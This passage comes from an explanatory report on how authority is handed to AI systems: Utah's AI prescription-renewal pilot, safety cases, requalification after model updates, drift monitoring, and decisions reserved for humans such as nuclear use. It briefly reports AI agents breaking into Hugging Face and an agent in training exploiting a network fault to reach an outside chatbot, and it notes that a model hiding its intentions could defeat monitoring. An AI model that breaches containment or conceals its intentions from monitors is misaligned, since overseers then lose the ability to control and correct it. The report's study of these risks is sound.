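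State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They have since set up a joint working group with the board.

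The reply is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, in which a physician still approves renewals, but a much weaker answer to the board's larger concern about what happens when that approval ends. The officials wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" before it advances, but gave no figure for this. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become episodic rather than continuous.

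The five-month figures are based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Their employer benefits when they agree with its AI, though they may have been conscientious. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critique from March, says there were then no plans for independent evaluation. The state later began an outside review. In October it announced outside evaluators along with new pilots, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Michelle Mello, who wrote the critique, is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

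An outside red team also found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The Office replied that safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Excluding those drugs removes the most obvious reason to attack the system. But a typical user who wants to avoid a doctor's appointment may also mislead it by denying side effects, without thinking of this as an attack.

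Critics also pointed out that the AI can work without a patient's full medical record. It checks a database of dispensed prescriptions, which doesn't reliably include test results, recent diagnoses or notes from a hospital stay. In its May memorandum, the Office accepted that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the kind Doctronic treats. But it rejected a strict requirement for records or a telehealth visit, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and document the reason if patients decline.

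Access is a legitimate concern, but one of the Office's arguments is unconvincing. The Office wrote that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it says recent kidney tests are relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

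The Office's proposals for particular drugs are more persuasive:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list.
- **Three drugs that prevent clots** would require questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.
- **Short courses of steroids** would never qualify for autonomous renewal, and long-term prednisone would require a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that.
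- **Chlorthalidone** would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The state's slides confirm that one drug has come off the list and that officials have clarified the process for others.

The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Nolla's contract prohibits such disclaimers from the start (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A company that has to pay for its AI's errors has less reason to move the AI to the next stage too early.

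### Rules for promotion and demotion

Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. Officials can therefore see the results before deciding what counts as good enough. It would be better to set the standard in advance. To enter the first stage, an AI should have done well on past cases of the same task, and its drug list and rules for calling a physician should be settled. To leave that stage, it should meet a limit on serious errors, with enough cases to show that it does.

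If the limit were one serious error in 1,000 recommendations, physicians would have to review 3,000 without finding any. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours, a modest amount of work for a system meant to serve tens of thousands of people. Finding enough patients could be harder. The Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. If it had reached its 250th patient by then, reaching 3,000 at the same pace would take seven years. Running the AI on old requests with known outcomes would shorten the wait, though the AI couldn't ask those patients questions.

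A company that profits when its AI is promoted to the next stage shouldn't make that decision or be the only source of data for it. In Utah the state decides, and it says it has no interest in any company's financial results. But the office that decides also negotiates the agreements and oversees the pilots, so it may find it awkward to conclude that a pilot has failed. Publishing the pass marks and the outside evaluators' findings before each promotion would make the decision easier to check.

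Demotion needs rules too. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand more information and a plan to fix the problem, and can end the agreement if the plan is inadequate. No particular error rate automatically sends the AI back to an earlier stage. Here is how such a trigger could work:

1. The AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and physicians review a random 5%, or 500.
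2. The acceptable rate is one serious error in 1,000, so a typical monthly sample contains either none or one.
3. If physicians find three or more in a month, every renewal needs advance approval again.
4. An AI at the acceptable rate would trip this rule in about 1.4% of months, or once in six years.
5. If its error rate rose to one in 100, the rule would have an 88% chance of catching this in the first month.

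By the end of that month, the AI would have made about 100 serious errors. Reviewing a larger share of prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs would reduce the damage, as would suspending a drug after a single serious injury until someone finds the cause. After a software update, the AI should also return to advance review for any tasks the update could affect, even if nothing has gone wrong.

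An AI system should also earn authority separately for each task. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and, eventually, some new prescriptions such as antibiotics. A good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how well it would handle either. The three pilots Utah announced in October, including Nolla's, could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

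One long-term approach in the state's slides would treat an AI like a new physician, with training that the FDA evaluates, a state-monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Residency is a good comparison for loosening supervision gradually. But a new physician gets a broad licence because people who have learned to treat many conditions can usually recognise when an unfamiliar one is beyond them. Nobody has shown that a prescribing AI can do this, so its licence should cover only the drugs and decisions on which it has been tested.

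## Safety cases: combining the evidence and keeping it current

Before officials in Utah let an AI prescribe without advance review, they have to weigh physicians' verdicts, test results, attempts to fool the AI and the rules for calling a doctor. A *safety case* brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are well established in industries such as nuclear power, and AI developers have begun to adopt them.

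### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this AI may shut off the steam without asking anyone". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds a fourth element, the *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Before the case is finished, its writers have to answer every defeater with more evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

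Many doubts about a safety case concern the step from what was measured to what the owner wants to know. Suppose an AI handled 1,500 simulated emergencies without a miss. It follows that the AI misses at most two real emergencies in 1,000 only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and the writers have to argue for that separately.

### A safety case for shutting off the steam

The chemical plant's shutdown AI makes a single delegated decision, so its safety case can be short. The owner will tolerate one fatal burst of the column in a million years. Five claims support the conclusion that the AI meets this limit:

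| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only a steam-control failure can burst the column, and one happens every two years | Hazard analysis and plant records | The analysis may have missed a danger during start-up |
| 2. The AI misses at most two of these failures in 1,000 | 1,500 simulated failures without a miss | The simulator may not match the plant |
| 3. If the AI freezes, a simple timer shuts off the steam | Engineers disconnected the AI repeatedly | An AI that is running but wrong won't trigger the timer |
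| 4. When the AI misses, the relief valve still opens 99 times in 100 | 300 valve tests without a failure | Residue may block the valve and the AI's pressure sensor together |
| 5. Operators notice a faulty sensor and stop the column | Drills with planted sensor faults | Real faults may be rarer and harder to spot |

Claims 1, 2 and 4 supply the numbers. If one burst in ten kills someone, the rate is 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.1 deaths a year, or one death in a million years. Claims 3 and 5 add no numbers, but they matter because the simulated tests assumed a working AI with good data. The timer (a run-time guard) and the operators help keep that assumption true.

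Some doubts lead to a change in the plant. The owner could answer the one about residue by moving the sensor to a cleaner pipe and inspecting the valve every month. The doubt about the simulator is much harder to answer and is the weakest point in the argument. The plant will have only about five real steam-control failures in ten years. Even if the AI handles all five, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 45% of such failures.

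### How confident the owner can be

If the owner is 95% confident in each of the five claims, one simple method multiplies the five figures, which gives 77% confidence in the whole case. A more cautious method adds up the five 5% doubts for a total of 25%, which leaves 75% confidence.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an argument that an AI could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about the future.

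Multiplying the confidence levels is valid only if the claims are independent. At the plant, the hazard analysis, the simulator and the operators' drills might all rely on the same mathematical model of the column. Suppose the only doubt about claims 1, 2 and 5 is a 5% chance that this model is wrong. The three claims are then true or false together, so the owner can be 95% confident in all three, whereas multiplication gives 86%.

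The same mistake is more dangerous when two arguments support one claim. Suppose simulated tests give 90% confidence that the AI meets its limit, and a separate calculation also gives 90%. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong, which leaves 99% confidence. But if both rely on the same model of the column, and that model is the only source of doubt, the second argument leaves confidence at 90%.

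Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier proposed both multiplying confidence and adding doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because the calculated confidence falls with every layer of argument and barely depends on the argument's content. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several supporting claims. For example, confidence can rise when two different checks test for the same fault, but not when the supporting claims must all hold.

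Some researchers object to any such number because it suggests a precision that nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of both numbers and words misleading people. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger, although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic first, then the defeaters, and only then estimate probabilities. This order is sensible because a false assumption does more harm than a confidence figure that is a few points off.

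The number of doubts answered doesn't show how much confidence a safety case deserves. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), one method reports how many defeaters (doubts about the argument) have been resolved out of the total, but doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. A plant owner may have answered nine doubts out of ten, but the plant could still be unsafe if the remaining doubt is whether the relief valve works.

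### How assurance goes wrong

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways assurance can fail. It can address the wrong risks, address the right risks with methods that are too weak, or leave its claims unexplained to the people affected.

They see the first as the main lesson of aviation. They write that investigators traced accidents involving modern aircraft to safety requirements that were wrong or incomplete, and none to a failure to check that the software met its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. An owner who spends the whole budget testing claim 2 could make the same mistake with claim 1.

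General-purpose AI makes this harder, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative uses in detail, each with its own hazards, and defining the worst events a system must withstand, as nuclear engineers do. They also criticise company safety frameworks for relying on weak tests and on adjustments to the AI itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer separate guards and several layers of defence.

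The most common criticism of safety cases is that they encourage *confirmation bias*. A team arguing that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

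Supporters accept the danger and offer several remedies. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes recording defeaters and their answers in the case, so that later reviewers can see which doubts the team considered. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend *counter-cases*, which argue that the system is unsafe, and a test of how much each piece of evidence is worth:

1. Estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. An AI that misses two demands in 10,000 passes 100 tests 98% of the time.
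2. Estimate how likely it would be if the claim were false. An AI that misses one in 50 passes 13% of the time.
3. Divide the first by the second. The clean run is about seven times as likely from the good AI.

Suppose the AI's developers also review it themselves, and would approve 99% of good systems and 90% of bad ones. Their approval is only 1.1 times as likely for a good system as for a bad one, so it should barely change anyone's mind, however thorough the report is.

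These remedies work only if people use them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that often found partial safety cases with no defeaters. The search left six safety arguments, including some by the researchers' own team. Companies keep many real cases confidential, so the search doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. A team can also record only the doubts it knows how to answer, so Barrett and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

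*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that there is little empirical evidence on how much safety cases help, although most practitioners consider them effective. These opinions are weak evidence because confirmation bias could affect them too.

### Who can say no

Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. Waymo's main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it groups the hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, how it drives or how the service is run. Waymo's own managers decide whether a software release is ready. The federal government doesn't approve automated cars before they go on the road, though it can investigate them and seek recalls. California requires a permit and can suspend it, as it did with Cruise in October 2023.

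UL 4600 is a standard for writing safety cases for autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It lists what a developer has to consider, including maintenance, human behaviour and changes after launch, but leaves the developer to choose and justify a maximum crash rate. It also calls for measurements in service that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true, and for an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. The assessor can refuse to confirm that a product complies, but this blocks a launch only where a law, a contract or the company's own rules require compliance.

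OpenAI began applying the idea to its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

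OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review between stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

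This answers part of Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism, since isolation doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. But monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions as it reasons, and behavioural tests are more informative when the model doesn't recognise them as tests. A model that hid its intentions could weaken both layers at once, so evaluators shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if the layers were independent.

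Another gap appeared on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is the more important change, because most of the delay came after a person had started checking.

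| | Who reviews the case | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its own managers | Its managers; California, through permits |
| UL 4600 | An independent assessor, who may be an employee | The assessor can refuse to confirm compliance |
| OpenAI | An internal advisory group, overseen by a board committee | The company's leadership |

The last row follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can approve or reject. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so this arrangement may change. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards. They can publish their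 findings, which puts pressure on the company, but this power is weaker than California's over Waymo's permit.

### Why evidence expires

A safety case describes one configuration of a system in one setting. Pan and colleagues consider its evidence valid only while both stay materially the same. They want developers to document every change to a model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow, and to retest whatever the change could affect.

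A new model version is the most obvious reason for evidence to expire. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release in August 2025, and driving with the previous release could not have revealed the fault. A change in stored information can do as much damage. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an AI assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though every component works as designed. Evidence can also expire when the surroundings change. If the plant starts distilling a liquid that boils at a lower temperature, pressure may rise faster than in any of the 1,500 tests.

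The owner therefore needs *version control*, a record of the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and reference data used in every test and every real decision. Otherwise nobody can tell which evidence applies to the system now in use. An owner who rents a model from another company also needs a promise that the supplier won't replace it without notice.

*Requalification* means repeating the tests that a change has made unreliable. For an AI that renews prescriptions, it could work like this:

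| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All tests of the AI's decisions |
| Reworded instructions | The same tests, because new wording can alter any answer |
| Updated drug database | Cases that involve the changed entries, and tests of the search tool |
| New group of patients | Cases drawn from that group |
| Heavier workload for reviewers | Measurement of how many errors they catch |

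An AI that modifies itself needs the same treatment. Pan and colleagues propose handling each change the AI keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and, if the change is consequential, human approval.

### Approving changes in advance

Asking a regulator to approve every update would slow down improvements, including safety repairs. The FDA offers makers of medical devices an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in 2024. A plan has three parts:

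1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
2. The method for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs a fresh review.

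If Doctronic had such a plan for making its AI less cautious, the plan might allow a new version that made no serious errors on 3,000 past requests the developers had never seen. It wouldn't cover injectable drugs, which bring different dangers. It should also limit the number of attempts, since each is another chance to pass by luck.

Advance approval suits narrow changes with predictable effects, but replacing the underlying language model can alter every answer the AI gives. If a plan allowed that, the regulator would in effect be approving a system nobody has seen, relying entirely on the tests in the plan.

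### Detecting gradual change

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, such as patients describing their symptoms differently or new drugs coming into use. A *control chart* helps an owner notice such drift by comparing each new result with the normal range.

Suppose physicians review a random 100 of the AI's renewals each week and normally disagree with nine, the rate among first reviewers in Doctronic's first five months. The owner wants to know quickly if this rises to 13. The simplest chart raises an alarm when one week's count is more than three standard deviations from the normal count. The standard deviation here is about 2.9, so the upper limit is 17.6 and 18 disagreements would trigger an alarm. If the true rate rose to 13%, this chart would take about 11 weeks on average to raise one.

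A *cumulative sum* chart is faster because it adds up small excesses:

1. Choose a reference value halfway between the normal and the worrying rate, in this case 11.
2. Each week, add the number of disagreements to the running total and subtract 11.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds 12.

| Week | Disagreements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
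| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 7 | 15 | 9 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 16 | 15: alarm |

No single week came close to 18, but the total passed 12 in the ninth week. On average, this chart would detect a rise to 13% in about seven weeks and would raise a false alarm less than once in ten years if the rate stayed at 9%.

Those figures assume that disagreements occur independently, but real counts often vary more than that assumption predicts. Pan and colleagues found in California's test-driving records that the monthly number of times Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's varied three times as much. If the physicians' disagreements varied twice as much as expected, perhaps because some physicians are stricter than others, the simple chart would give a false alarm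 once or twice a year instead of once in five or six years. The owner should set the chart's limits from several months of real data.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the AI has become worse, the patients have changed, or a stricter physician has joined. One way to find out is to give the AI the same 200 old requests every week. If its answers change, the AI or its tools have changed. If they don't, the cause is more likely the patients or the reviewers.

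This chart is too coarse to detect an increase in rare, severe errors. A rise from one dangerous renewal in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would add about one disagreement every 11 weeks, too few to distinguish from chance. Those errors need separate triggers for returning the AI to closer review.

### When models change faster than evidence arrives

Suppose physicians review 500 of the AI's decisions a month. By the rule of three, they would have to review 3,000 decisions without finding a serious error, which takes six months, to show that the AI makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 decisions. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each version gets only 1,500 reviews. Even if those reviews find no serious errors, they can only show that the rate is below one in 500.

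Combining the reviews from four versions over a year gives 6,000 reviews and a limit of one serious error in 2,000, but that limit applies only to the average of the four versions. The newest version could have twice that error rate, one in 1,000, and still have a 22% chance of completing its 1,500 reviews without a serious error. A large fleet can avoid this problem by collecting evidence faster, as Waymo does by driving millions of miles a week, but the chemical plant's AI faces too few real demands to do the same.

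Some evidence stays valid when the model changes. The hazard analysis, the relief valve's test record and the frequency of steam-control failures do not depend on which AI is installed. Old test cases are still useful, especially those that earlier versions got wrong. Evidence about how guards and reviewers perform carries over only partly, because a new model may fail on different cases, which the guard or reviewer may also miss.

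Evidence about the old model's decisions can carry over if someone compares the two versions directly. For the prescribing AI:

1. Physicians reviewed 3,000 of the old version's decisions and found no dangerous renewals, so its rate is below about one in 1,000.
2. The developer runs the new version on 30,000 past requests. It never renews a prescription that the old version refused, so it does this in fewer than about one case in 10,000.
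3. The new version can make a dangerous renewal only where the old one did too, or where the two disagree. Its rate is therefore below the sum of the two limits, 1.1 in 1,000.

Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%, because the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%. To reach the same limit and confidence without the comparison, physicians would have to review about 2,100 of the new version's decisions and find none dangerous. The comparison requires them to review only the disagreements, and here there were none.

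The method works best when the new model makes nearly the same decisions as the old one, but developers usually adopt a new model because it makes better, and therefore different, decisions. If it renewed 600 of the 30,000 prescriptions that its predecessor refused, physicians would have to judge all 600. Conservative Bayesian inference can also count the old version's record as evidence for the new one, but only if someone can justify the belief that the new version is at least as safe. A higher benchmark score isn't enough to justify that belief, because reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy.

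An owner can also keep the old version in charge while the new one makes decisions that nobody carries out. This provides evidence on current cases without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes, although patients wait longer for its improvements. Delay is harder to justify when the old version has a known security flaw. The owner could then install the new version and, if time allows, go back to having a person approve each decision until the new version has its own record. The plant's shutdown AI must act too quickly for that, so its owner should replace the model rarely or rely on a guard that can prevent a burst whichever model is running.

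## Decisions kept for people whatever the tests show

Under a safety case, the owner may let the AI act alone if the evidence is good enough. Some governments and researchers think that a few decisions should stay with people however good the evidence is. They argue that such decisions come up too rarely to test, can't be undone, are made against an opponent, or need a person to be accountable for them. Better evidence could weaken only some of these arguments.

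### What better evidence could change

Missile warning is an extreme case of a decision too rare to test. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and an AI detects every attack but raises a false alarm once in ten years. Only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in a million days, or about 2,700 years. By the rule of three, showing it was this reliable would take about 8,200 years without a false alarm.

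Mid-air collisions, like nuclear missile attacks, are too rare to study directly, but engineers could simulate collisions because radar had recorded millions of flight hours and many close encounters. Nobody has comparable records for missile attacks. Testers can therefore overcome rarity when near misses are common enough to build a realistic simulator, but otherwise it may be a permanent obstacle.

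Some decisions should stay with people because a system's first error could be too disastrous for its owners to learn from. Utah can extend an AI's authority in stages because an early error would probably harm one patient and lead to a correction. Owners can't rely on early errors to improve a system if the first one could start a nuclear war, and more testing can only make that error less likely. A decision can still be delegated even if it can't be undone, as a car's emergency braking is.

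Adaptive tests help evaluate a system that will face an opponent, but a hostile state has good reason to save its best deception for a real crisis. Testers can find many weaknesses in peacetime and still not know whether they have found the one that state would exploit.

The need for someone answerable doesn't depend on how often the system fails. Even a system that never failed wouldn't provide a person to question, punish or vote out of office. Some people conclude that a person must make every decision to kill. Others think a machine can make that decision if a named commander chooses to use the weapon and answers for the results. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned on ethical grounds. Anyone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person has no reason to change their mind when its error rate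 falls.

### Language models in industrial plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, led the work. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

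They give several reasons. A language model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and operators may act on it. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Engineers may be unable to find out why it made a decision, which slows repairs and complicates audits. Attackers can manipulate it, and it may respond too slowly for equipment with strict time limits. When an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice, and closer links between automatic actions make one failure more likely to cause others.

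The agencies don't object to AI in general. They list established and potential uses at each level of a plant, from the equipment up to the office:

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
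| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Spotting early signs of faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse data for threats |

Language models typically belong at the top two levels, where they can use data exported from the plant. The chemical plant's shutdown AI might be acceptable at Level 1 if it were a small model built only for that job. But the agencies also advise owners to limit an AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. The plant's owner would struggle to follow this advice, because the operator's main weakness is reacting too late.

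Two other recommendations fit the plant better. Owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job, which favours a simple pressure switch. If they use AI, they should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

Almost all of these reasons could weaken as models improve. The exception is the agencies' statement that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which no test result would change. The agencies allow for improvement by writing "almost certainly", but they give no failure rate at which a language model would qualify. The guidance is voluntary, so a plant owner can ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

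### Infrastructure that can't go back

A utility can also lose the ability to take a decision back from an AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The researchers see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes.

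They also point out that AI and the electricity grid depend on each other. AI helps to manage the grid, but it runs in data centres that need electricity, so a power failure could disable an AI that operators were counting on to restore power. The researchers want safeguards now, before it becomes too expensive to change course. The risk of losing the AI in a power failure is a stronger reason to keep people trained and equipped to run the grid than to have them make every decision.

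A person can't answer for a decision that nobody can trace. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, but regulators also see risks. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state has audited its utilities' use of AI, and that its regulators warned that growing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

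Another proposal divides authority by type of situation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI copes with uncertainty it can represent statistically but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training. They recommend *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI acts only within set limits. A grid operator could let an AI handle ordinary changes in demand but leave crises to people. But someone or something still has to recognise that a crisis has begun, and failures can spread before people understand them.

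### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

The clearest commitments to keep a decision for people concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each pledged to maintain human control over them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement. These are political commitments, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them.

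In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This pledge covered more than the final order. The framework that the Biden administration issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human.

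The public can't tell whether current policy keeps that prohibition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Donald Trump on June 5, rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days. Congress had separately declared, in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, so the rescission doesn't mean an AI may now order a launch.

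Even a firm rule about the final launch order may protect less than it seems to. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for all nuclear-armed countries to conduct a new kind of *fail-safe review*. This is a comprehensive, independent and regular check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, argues that reviewers have to look well beyond the launch order because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

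Williams writes that past reviews relied on three assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that new technology can be adequately tested. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how far AI has spread through nuclear systems. This supports Williams's proposal, because an independent reviewer with access could find out.

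### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US rules for other weapons are more permissive. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. One purpose of the 2023 version is to make failures less likely and less harmful.

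The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each shot. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to a statement Breaking Defense reported at the time of the 2023 revision. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The policy therefore makes people answerable for choosing to use a weapon, even if the weapon selects its own target.

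NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged officials to tighten the definitions. People often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, although they describe different roles for the operator. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable and requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, which they could do without approving any decision in advance.

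The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people apply the directive too narrowly, to drones and munitions. Software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide which drone should strike. The researchers want the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is sensible, because otherwise a strict review could cover a drone that only carries out commands but miss the software that issues them.

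Testing that software is harder than testing a munition. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent that stores memories, for example, may behave differently a week after its test even though nobody has changed it. The tests can meet every procedural requirement and still not show how the agent will behave in the field.

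Richard and colleagues don't rule out using such agents. They think evaluators could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission, if the methods for testing them mature. Commanders would then have to keep collecting evidence while an agent is in service and set a date when the old evidence expires. This would help with stability and changing conditions, but it wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for a death.

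### Language models in simulated wars

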